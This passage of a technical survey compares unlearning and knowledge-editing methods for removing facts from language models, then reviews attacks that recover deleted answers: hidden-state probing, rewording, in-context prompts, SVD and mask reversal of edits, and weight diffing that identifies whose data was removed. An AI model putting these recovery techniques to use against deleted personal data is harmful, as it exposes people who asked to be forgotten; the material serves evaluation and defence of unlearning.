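| GA+GD | 0.57 | 0.477 | 0.10 | 0.081 |
| NPO+GD | 0.38 | 0.482 | 0.32 | 0.184 |
| DPO+GD | 0.45 | 0.504 | 0.38 | 0.336 |
| Plain task vectors | 0.40 | 0.483 | 0.30 | 0.296 |
| ALKN | 0.37 | 0.513 | 0.33 | 0.453 |

ALKN kept 87% of the original utility, much more than the other methods in the table, though less than the "over 95%" that Wuerkaixi and colleagues mention in their introduction. Without the token weighting, final utility was only 0.335, but the model forgot more, with an overlap of 0.23. The weighting helps partly by preventing unnecessary forgetting.

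Longer texts were harder. When Llama-2-7B had to forget three Harry Potter books in turn, the two NPO methods reduced its overlap on retained material to zero. With ALKN, the overlap fell from 0.69 to 0.46. When requests alternated between Harry Potter books and news articles, utility fell less after a request that followed an unrelated one, which suggests that similar requests are harder to handle in sequence. Requests to forget information about people are likely to be similar.

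### Separating representations and smoothing attention

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, try to reduce the overlap between forgotten and retained knowledge inside the model. They add a contrastive loss to existing gradient methods:

$$2\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[\log\left(1+e^{(s(a_i,n_j)-s(a_i,p_i))/\tau}\right)\right]$$

The vector $a_i$ represents a text to be forgotten, $p_i$ a paraphrase of it and $n_j$ a text to be retained. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar retained texts, and $\mathbb{E}_{i,j}$ is the average over all pairs of forgotten and retained texts in a training step. The loss pulls each forgotten text towards its paraphrase and pushes it away from retained texts, so that the forgetting loss does less damage to the rest.

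They made Llama-2-7B forget news articles from MUSE in four consecutive requests. The model lost 37.1% of its retained knowledge with SimNPO alone, but only 3.0% with the contrastive loss added. However, the contrastive variant had retained less in their one-batch test on the same news data, where its word overlap on retained questions was 0.42, compared with 0.48 for SimNPO. If the sequences began near those levels, overlap ended at about 0.41 with the contrastive loss and 0.30 without it.

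The variant's forgetting also weakened with each request. Some of its stability may therefore come from removing less, and a service that used it would unlearn less for people who asked later.

Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, train the model to imitate a more forgetful version of itself. They create this teacher by changing the softmax function in each attention layer, which decides how much each token draws on earlier ones:

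$$\text{Softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\tau\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In this formula, $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are attention's query, key and value matrices, not the keys and values of a closed-form edit, and $d_k$ is the dimension of a key. The temperature $\tau$ is 1 in an ordinary model, and a higher value spreads attention more evenly. If a token's attention is split 90% to 10% between two earlier tokens, raising $\tau$ from 1 to 2.3, the value in the main TOFU test, changes the split to about 72% to 28%.

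This makes the teacher much worse at predicting names and other factual words but only slightly worse at predicting grammatical words such as "is" and "the". The developer then trains the model to match the teacher's predictions on the forget set and trains it as usual on the retain set. Because the target is fixed, training does not keep lowering the old answer's probability without limit. The model should then reply fluently without stating the fact, though it won't necessarily refuse.

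Zare Zade and colleagues used UniErase's two stream sizes, ten rounds of 40 questions and nine of 400, and added a third of ten rounds of 200. They scored each method by averaging utility and forgetting. Gradient ascent scored close to zero in all three streams. NPO and "I don't know" training began fairly well in the two larger streams but declined sharply. Over the nine rounds of 400, attention smoothing stayed at about 75, compared with about 70 for training towards random guessing and about 45 for DPO.

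An average of forgetting and utility can mislead. In the study's one-batch test with 20 authors, DPO scored 74 for forgetting and zero for utility, an average of 37. A steady average of 45 could therefore come from a model that refuses almost everything.

### Whether editing handles sequences better

Among these studies, only Yu and colleagues compare editing directly with gradient unlearning, and their results favour editing. UniErase, the editing method, performed much better over ten rounds than gradient ascent, NPO or DPO. Newer gradient methods also remain effective over similar sequences of requests, but none of these studies compares them with editing. Attention smoothing's score of 75 cannot be ranked against UniErase's similar balance score, because the two studies calculate forgetting and retention differently.

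The learning rate may also have hurt the gradient methods in the UniErase comparison. Yu and colleagues give one rate for all their tests and mention no reduction between rounds. Wuerkaixi and colleagues found that, with a constant rate, most gradient methods start to forget too much by the second or third request, so they halved the rate after each request. Gradient ascent still failed, but halving the rate might have narrowed the gap for other methods in the UniErase comparison.

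Scores taken at each request's own turn can also overstate how well any method works. If earlier requests have already damaged the model's knowledge of an author, that damage counts as successful forgetting when the author's turn comes. In CAE's results, Buffett's score had fallen by more than two thirds before anyone tried to remove him. Without the earlier measurements, his score of 0.08 right after his own removal would have looked like the result of a single precise edit. A better test would measure all past and future requests after every round, as Han and colleagues did, and add people who never appear in any request.

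Most of these streams also use TOFU's invented authors, whose profiles are very similar. This similarity probably increases interference between rounds, and the results may not carry over to real people whom a model learned about from varied sources.

The most serious limit of these tests is the small number of rounds. A service that received one request a day would pass ten rounds in less than two weeks. UniErase's longer stream covers 3,600 questions, but in only nine edits. In general editing research, Llama-3-8B kept working for about ten rounds of 100 MEMIT edits but had collapsed by the twentieth, so a test that stopped at ten rounds would have missed the failure.

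Over about ten rounds of requests, a well-protected edit therefore seems to work better than the older gradient methods at their usual settings. There is not yet good evidence that edits handle sequences of requests better than gradient methods in general, or that either approach would keep working through years of requests.

### Recomputing one edit over all requests

A developer can avoid a sequence of edits by keeping the original model. When a new request arrives, the developer discards the current edit and computes a new one from the original weights, covering every request so far. Let $W_0$ be an original down-projection matrix, and let $K_i$ and $V_i$ hold the keys and new values for the requests in round $i$. After $T$ rounds, the least-squares edit is

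$$\Delta_T = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_iK_i^{T}\right)\left(K_rK_r^{T}+\sum_{i=1}^{T}K_iK_i^{T}\right)^{-1},\qquad R_i = V_i - W_0K_i$$

where the superscript $T$ on a matrix still means its transpose. The formula gives old and new requests equal weight, so a later request cannot overwrite an earlier one unnoticed. The edit also starts from undamaged weights each time, so errors from one round do not carry over to the next.

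In a single layer, a sequence of edits can produce exactly the same matrix. Suppose that the edits so far minimise the total squared error, and the developer now adds a further change $\delta$. The error on the old requests and retained keys rises by

$$\lVert\delta K_r\rVert^2 + \sum_{i<T}\lVert\delta K_i\rVert^2$$

because all terms proportional to $\delta$ itself cancel at a minimum. Minimising this increase together with the error on the new requests is therefore the same problem as solving for all the requests at once. AlphaEdit's term for earlier edits plays this role.

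Recomputing helps when the assumptions behind this result fail. Real edits usually change several layers, so changes in the lower layers make the stored keys for the higher ones inaccurate. The search for each new value also begins from a model that earlier edits have altered. Recomputing should help even more when an editor leaves out the term for earlier edits, as UniErase's printed formula does.

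The amount of computation depends on whether the developer saves results from earlier rounds. If every round repeats the whole procedure for all requests so far, $T$ equal rounds take $(T+1)/2$ times as much work as handling each request once, which is 5.5 times for ten rounds and 183 times for a year of daily rounds. But the developer can save the new values from earlier rounds, since they are computed from the original model and remain valid. Finding these values takes up most of MEMIT's running time, so saving them makes each new round much faster.

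Recomputing does not remove the limits on a single large edit. MEMIT still damaged some neighbouring facts when it made 10,000 edits in one batch, and a model seems to become less likely to produce UniErase's token as one edit covers more facts.

The greater difficulty is privacy. The developer has to keep the original model, which still contains everything people asked to have removed, and anyone who steals it gets all of that information. The developer also has to keep the requests, which would form a compact list of sensitive questions, perhaps with the answers, that is much easier to search than a language model.

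If an edit changes only one layer, the developer could delete the questions and keep only the two sums in the formula. In Llama-3.1-8B, these sums are matrices of 58.7 million and 205.5 million numbers, however many requests there have been. The sums alone no longer give an exact result when several layers are edited, because the developer has to run the old questions through the edited lower layers to get accurate keys for the higher ones.

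Even the sums could reveal who had made a request. The keys for 3,600 questions span at most 3,600 of the 14,336 dimensions. Each of those keys lies entirely within that span, while a key in a random direction would have only about a quarter of its squared length there. Someone with access to the sums and the model could therefore compute the key for a person's name and estimate whether that person had made a request.

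Another option is to store only names and have the original model regenerate the questions, as the MAGE system does. This avoids storing the private details outside the model, but the list of names still shows who asked to be forgotten.

The available tests give indirect evidence on how much recomputing would help. *The Mirage of Model Editing* reports that MEMIT did best at factual corrections when it made them all in one batch. UniErase had similar balance scores for one batch of 400 and ten rounds of 40, which suggests that recomputing would help it little over a stream this short. For gradient methods, Wuerkaixi and colleagues compared unlearning all the requests jointly with unlearning them in turn, and they cite the result as further evidence of cascading degradation.

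A developer could also combine the two approaches by editing the current model as soon as each request arrives and recomputing from the original model once a month. This would limit the sequence to a month of edits and need only 12 recomputations a year, but the developer would still have to keep the original model and the list of requests.

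## What can still be recovered after an edit

Even if a developer destroys the original model and the list of requests, the edited model may still contain answers that it no longer gives. How much this matters depends on who has access to the model. Users of a chat service can only ask questions, while anyone who downloads the weights can also read the hidden states, undo changes and train the model further. A person with a legal claim to deletion may object to any remaining trace, even one ordinary users could never reach.

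### Twenty candidates for a deleted answer

Later tests build on work from 2023, in which Patil and colleagues tried to recover facts that they had deleted from GPT-J. They count an answer as leaked if it is among 20 candidates drawn from the edited model. This threshold is reasonable because a thief can try 20 passwords and a harasser can write to 20 email addresses. Also, someone who asked a developer to remove their work address might not accept that it is still one of 20 addresses the model produces.

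The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an earlier layer's hidden state instead of the last one, which gives a rough idea of which token the model would predict at that layer. In edited models, the old answer often became likely in the middle layers but was no longer likely by the last one. Patil and colleagues collected candidate answers from tokens that ranked high in intermediate layers, or whose probability changed sharply between layers. Their other test only reworded the question, so it needed no access to the model's internals.

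The table shows how many CounterFact answers leaked. The hidden-state column gives the more successful of the two ways of choosing tokens.

| Editor | Aim of the edit | Leaked from hidden states | Leaked by rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Answer "dummy" | 38% | 29% |
| ROME | Make the old answer unlikely | 25% | 23% |
| ROME | Hide the answer in intermediate layers too | 2.4% | 28% |
| MEMIT | Answer "dummy" | 73% | 49% |
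| MEMIT | Make the old answer unlikely | 46% | 34% |
| MEMIT | Hide the answer in intermediate layers too | 39% | 51% |

With ROME and the "dummy" answer, a single candidate from the hidden states was enough for 18% of the facts.

The traces remain because the usual search for a new value considers only the model's final output. It does not restrict what intermediate layers predict, and the unedited layers can still add the old answer to the hidden state before later ones override it. The defence in the third and sixth rows changes the search so that it also maximises

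$$-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}\sum_{w} D^{\ell}_{w}\log D^{\ell}_{w}$$

where $L$ is a set of layers and $D^{\ell}_{w}$ is the probability that the logit lens gives token $w$ at layer $\ell$. This quantity, the entropy, is highest when all tokens are equally likely. The defence nearly eliminated leaks from hidden states with ROME, but it worked much less well with MEMIT. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may make it easier to attack, or that MEMIT's edits may simply have been weaker.

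The defence did not help against rewording, because it flattens the predictions only for the prompt used in the edit. Adding paraphrases to the edit did not help either, unless the edit was so aggressive that accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by about 28 percentage points. Any user can exploit this weakness by rewording a question. AlphaEdit's performance fell less when Li and colleagues reworded questions for Llama-2, though they measured word overlap rather than whether the deleted answer appeared among 20 candidates.

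Some of the leaks may be lucky guesses. The tests used facts with single-token answers, such as countries and languages, and a model that had never learned where a town is could still include the right country in a list of 20. If the answer were a phone number, guessing would explain almost none of the leak. Comparing the edited model with one that never learned the fact would show how much of the leak comes from memory.

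### Old answers that return in context

An edited model can also return to its old answer when other text comes before the question. Xie, Cao and colleagues call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025). In their example, an edit changes the American president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The model gives the new answer when asked directly but returns to Biden if the prompt first asks whether Joe Biden is the president.

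The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the old answer after an edit when the prompt included one of three kinds of added text: a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question that names the old answer. All three editors had succeeded on every edited prompt without the added text.

| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
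| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which a model had already returned to the old answer after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these figures do not show how often edits fail in general. They did not use AlphaEdit to choose the cases, however, and its high figures do show that the same facts tend to be vulnerable under different editors.

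The added text also contains or describes the old answer, so the model may be copying from the prompt instead of remembering. The study traced the return of the old answer to particular attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, in the later layers. Switching off the most prominent heads in the ROME-edited Llama-3 lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36%. But attention brings in information from other tokens, so these heads could be carrying the answer from the added text. Repeating the test with a different wrong answer in the prompt would help separate copying from memory.

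Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. When they removed the most influential 10% of the directions in which the prominent attention heads write their output, the old answer's probability fell from 54% to 29%.

A user who can reach the model only through an interface has to supply the old answer to exploit this weakness, so it is more useful for checking a suspicion than for discovering a secret. It could still harm someone who asked for deletion, if the model readily confirms a rumour about them. A long conversation creates similar conditions when an earlier message mentions the answer, but the experiment tested only single prompts.

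### Undoing an edit from the weights

Subtracting a closed-form update from the edited matrix restores the original. Someone who has only the edited weights does not know the update, but may be able to estimate it. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observe that an edit makes its new answer unusually prominent in the matrix. They therefore take the singular value decomposition of the edited matrix and drop the $k$ terms with the largest singular values.

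In GPT-2 XL, the strongest term was almost parallel to ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama-3-8B, the edit was spread over several terms. The method doesn't require training, a copy of the original weights or knowledge of the edited fact. The table gives the best result for each model, measured by how often the next token matched the original model's.

| Editor | Model | Terms dropped | Original next token restored |
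|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 11 | 95% |
| ROME | Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 63% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 54 | 75% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 55% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 475 | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 2,162 | 64% |

When the researchers made 1,000 edits, either in one batch or in ten batches of 100, the method still restored between 47% and 81% of the original next tokens. Making more edits therefore gives little protection against this kind of reversal.

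However, restoring the next token is easier than recovering the fact. One edit had made GPT-2 XL name Melbourne as the place where Concha Espina died. After the reversal, the model again continued with "the age of", as the original model had, but this did not give a place of death, and the age changed from 84 to 87. The researchers also chose the best $k$ by comparing the results with the original outputs, which someone with only the edited model would not have.

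Each edited matrix in Llama-3 has at most 4,096 terms, so reversing AlphaEdit's edits removed more than half of these terms, starting with the strongest. Since the model still produced its original next token for 64% of the prompts, other parts of the network must have supplied much of the information. This supports the earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that an edit can work in a layer where the model doesn't store the fact.

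All these edits inserted false facts. Unlearning edits might be easier to reverse, though the experiments did not test this. Edits that train the model to give the same refusal can build up a single large singular value, so dropping the corresponding term might remove much of the refusal behaviour at once.

Youssef and colleagues also trained models to read an inserted answer from the edited weights. Accuracy was between 88% and nearly 100% for ROME and an improved version of it, but below 3% for AlphaEdit. In unlearning, the inserted answer would usually be a refusal, so recovering it would reveal little, but the type of fact removed could be more sensitive. A simple classifier identified this type, or relation, from 30 possibilities for 65% of ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and 27% of those to Llama-3, compared with about 4% for guessing. Someone might therefore learn that a developer had removed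 a birthplace or an employer without learning whose it was.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that different edits depend on many of the same weights. They trained a single mask to reverse a large collection of ROME or MEMIT edits by setting chosen entries of an edited matrix to zero, then applied it to edits it had not been trained on. The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one layer. With the mask applied, the model again preferred the original answer to the inserted one for 68% to 82% of the new edits, depending on the editor and model, and its top prediction matched the original model's for 60% to 78%.

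The researchers attribute this to an amplified signal from the edited layer, which later attention layers weight so heavily that it overrides the original answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 35 times as much to the new answer as it had to the original answer before the edit. Later MLP blocks behaved much as they had before, and the mask removed the extra attention while leaving those blocks largely unaffected. When the researchers kept the mask in place during new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits depended heavily on the masked weights.

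This is stronger evidence of surviving knowledge than the experiment with added text, because the prompt does not supply the old answer. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts instead of overwriting them. They did not test AlphaEdit or edits that make the model refuse to answer, and they trained the mask on edits whose original answers they knew.

Suppression may also explain why edits fail to carry over to related facts. If an edit makes Lyon the capital of France, a consistent model would also change its answers to other questions that depend on the capital, but Holmov and colleagues note that current editors do not achieve this. In unlearning, the equivalent danger is that a multi-hop question, which requires the model to combine several facts, could still recover the removed information. For example, it might describe a person through their work and then ask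 for their birthplace. The experiments on reversing edits did not include such questions, but Consistency-Aware Editing's uneven results on questions that do not name the person suggest that the risk is real.

Reversing an edit in these ways requires access to the weights, so it mainly concerns developers who release them. These developers cannot rely on a refusal remaining in place. With UniErase, someone running the model could even block the unlearning token without changing the weights.

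### Comparing the model before and after

A developer who has already released the original weights faces a different problem. Old copies still contain the deleted answers, and comparing them with the edited version can show which answers the developer wanted to remove. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, derive this from the closed-form formulas. Write $C = K_rK_r^T$ for the retained keys and $R$ for the residual. MEMIT's update then satisfies

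$$\Delta C = R\left(I + K_f^TC^{-1}K_f\right)^{-1}K_f^T$$

Each row of the matrix on the left is a combination of the forget keys. A key depends mostly on the subject's name and very little on the rest of the sentence, so the update contains information that can identify the people or things the edit was about. A hundred text samples were enough to estimate $C$ for this purpose.

Sun and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-J, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a list of candidate names that included the edited subjects. For batches of 100 edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, they identified 94% to 99% of the subjects. They then searched for the question behind each edit by looking for questions that the edited model answered with unusually high confidence. They put the most likely questions to the original model. With MEMIT, the original answer was among the top 20 results for 74%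 to 81% of CounterFact edits and 42% to 65% of zsRE edits.

Another version of the method needs only the models' output probabilities from before and after the edit, and it found 43% to 96% of the subjects in batches of 100. A service that shows token probabilities could therefore reveal something about its deletion requests to anyone who had recorded the probabilities before the edit, even if it never releases the weights.

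Such an edit could be worse than no edit for the person who asked for deletion. It cannot remove the answer from copies that others already have, and it marks that person's data as worth looking for. UniErase uses AlphaEdit's formula, so its updates probably carry a similar fingerprint. However, the attack needs a list of candidates, which is easier to compile for celebrities than for private individuals.

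Sun and colleagues propose a defence that mixes the keys of unrelated subjects into the update while keeping its effect on the real forget keys:

$$\tilde K = K_f + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert K_f\rVert_2}{\lVert K_{\text{decoy}}\rVert_2}\,K_{\text{decoy}}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is a matrix's largest singular value, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the decoys. A perfect attack on 100 subjects would rank them at an average position of 50.5. On Llama-3, setting $\alpha = 5$ moved the true subjects' average position in the attacker's ranking from 51 to 394, while MEMIT's edits still succeeded 96% of the time. With $\alpha = 7$, AlphaEdit's success rate dropped to 46%. Raising $\alpha$ also made the model somewhat less accurate about the decoy subjects, which were unrelated to the request.

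### Removing neurons and lowering a token's rank

Much of the leakage occurs because an edit makes a new answer stronger and leaves the old one in place. Some editing methods instead change the parts of the network that promote the old answer. GROM and ZeroUnlearn do this with closed-form updates. Other methods look for the individual neurons or features that contribute to the old answer.

DEPN (Wu and colleagues, 2023) looks for the "privacy neurons" responsible for a memorised secret and sets them to zero. This also removes any support those neurons give to unrelated text. In *REVS*, Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) keep the neurons but reduce their support for the secret. They report that this works significantly better than setting neurons to zero.

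In *REVS*, a neuron is a column $n_j$ of the down-projection matrix, and the MLP block's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its activation. For each layer that strongly promotes a secret token $t$, the method selects neurons that are highly active on the prompt and closely associated with that token. It then converts each neuron into a list of token scores with the unembedding matrix $U$, replaces the score for $t$ with a low value $l$, and converts the list back:

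$$n_j^* = U^{\dagger}\left(Un_j + (l - (Un_j)_t)\,e_t\right)$$

Here $U^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $U$, the closest available substitute for an inverse, and $e_t$ is 1 at token $t$ and 0 elsewhere. If the columns of $U$ are independent, this simplifies to

$$n_j^* = n_j + (l - (Un_j)_t)\,U^{\dagger}e_t$$

The edit therefore moves the neuron in one direction, which depends on the secret token. The method repeats this step with lower and lower values of $l$ until the token has fallen far enough in the ranking. It has to repeat the step because a neuron has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so it cannot reproduce an arbitrary list of scores. In Llama-3-8B, a neuron has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so on average only about 3% of the requested change in a token's score remains after the scores are converted back into neuron entries.

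An attacker needs the whole secret, so the method targets only its two rarest tokens. Ashuach and colleagues tested it on email addresses and web addresses that Llama-3-8B had memorised in its original training, and on invented social security numbers they taught it. In the table, the forgetting score is 100 if at least one of the two tokens always falls outside the 100 most likely tokens. The second figure is the percentage of other memorised strings of the same kind that the model can still reproduce.

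| Method | Social security numbers | Email addresses | Web addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVS | 99 / 82 | 60 / 66 | 78 / 31 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 64 / 24 | 53 / 49 | 59 / 19 |
| MEMIT, aimed at the old tokens | 31 / 23 | 64 / 25 | 34 / 12 |
| Patil and colleagues' entropy defence | 5 / 1 | 70 / 20 | 33 / 8 |
| NPO with KL term | 39 / 6 | 24 / 51 | 11 / 51 |

The entropy defence had worked well on single facts with ROME, but it failed on 100 social security numbers deleted together. REVS had the best overall balance on all three data sets, although it damaged most of the web addresses the model should have kept.

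The researchers then searched every layer for the secret tokens, using the logit lens, the changes between layers, and prompts with random characters inserted. REVS resisted these attacks best in every test except the one on Llama-3's email addresses, where it came a close second. This makes it a good candidate for a developer who releases weights and needs to remove known strings. It is less suitable for removing everything about a person, because the developer has to know the exact text. Ashuach and colleagues say it still needs testing on more secrets and against more detailed probes of the model's internals.

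### Erasing a whole concept

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) presents PISCES, a method for removing whole subjects such as Harry Potter or uranium. PISCES works on the same columns of the down-projection matrix but uses a sparse autoencoder to separate each column into features. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to describe a vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and many of the dictionary's entries correspond to recognisable topics.

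The method first finds features that promote words related to the concept, and a person checks the selection. For each selected feature $f$, it then finds the highest value in any column, $\hat m_f$, and replaces every value of at least $\tau\hat m_f$ with $-\mu\hat m_f$. The threshold $\tau$ limits how many columns change, since rebuilding each one introduces a small error, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the edit. Making the value negative pushes the model away from the concept instead of only removing the feature's support for it.

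Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared PISCES with two editing methods and with the gradient methods ELM and RMU. The results for Gemma-2-2B are percentages of the original model's scores.

| Method | Questions about the concept | Similar subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 |

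PISCES removed about as much as the best of the other methods and did less damage. MEMIT and AlphaEdit did the most damage.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) later found a smaller difference in forgetting when it tested PISCES on eight concepts, including baseball and ancient Rome. When the models answered in their own words, accuracy on the concept was 6.5% for Gemma-2-2B and 5.3% for Llama-3.1-8B after PISCES, compared with 8.2% and 4.8% after RMU. PISCES worked best on open questions like these, which fits its aim of stopping a model from generating text about a concept. A model could still recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice list.

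PISCES also depends on the autoencoder having clear features for the concept. The autoencoder is likely to have some for Harry Potter but probably has none for a private individual who appears in a few web pages. The method is therefore better suited to removing copyrighted or dangerous subjects than to handling most privacy requests.

### Relearning and quantisation

Anyone who can train a model may be able to restore forgotten knowledge with a little further training, known as relearning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this for editing and gradient methods. After relearning, Gemma's accuracy on the erased concepts rose to 79.5% of its original level with AlphaEdit, 79.4% with RMU and 85.4% with ELM. With MEMIT it reached only 52.1%, but the edited model had lost about half its ability to follow general instructions, so damage to the model may partly explain the lower figure. The error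 margins are roughly 12 to 16 percentage points, so the differences between methods are uncertain.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that PISCES was 28% to 38% more robust to relearning than leading earlier methods, plausibly because it alters the features that express the concept. If a model has only been taught to refuse, the knowledge remains intact and further training can easily weaken the refusal. Not all editing methods share this advantage, since AlphaEdit did no better than RMU.

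Relearning is mainly a risk for models with open weights, but also for services that let customers fine-tune a hosted model. It can also happen by accident if a developer later trains an edited model on new text that mentions the forgotten subject.

Quantisation can also bring information back, even when no one is trying to recover it. Developers quantise a model to save memory, rounding each weight to one of a small number of levels. If the rounding cancels enough of the changes made during unlearning, the old answers may return. Xie and colleagues cite work by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues whose title describes a "catastrophic failure" of unlearning through quantisation. None of the tests of edited models described above included quantisation.

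The size of an edit's weight changes gives some idea of the risk that quantisation will undo it. A single ROME edit changed a fifth of the weights in GPT-2 XL's edited matrix by more than 7.7%. Suppose a 4-bit model has 16 evenly spaced levels from −1 to 1, so that neighbouring levels are 0.133 apart. A 7.7% change would move a weight near 0.5 by about 0.039, and the weight would round to the same level as before about 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time it would move a whole level, and across thousands of weights those moves could preserve much of the edit's average effect. Smaller changes spread over the whole model, as in gradient unlearning with a low learning rate, may be more fragile. A developer who plans to release a quantised version should therefore repeat the forgetting tests on that version.
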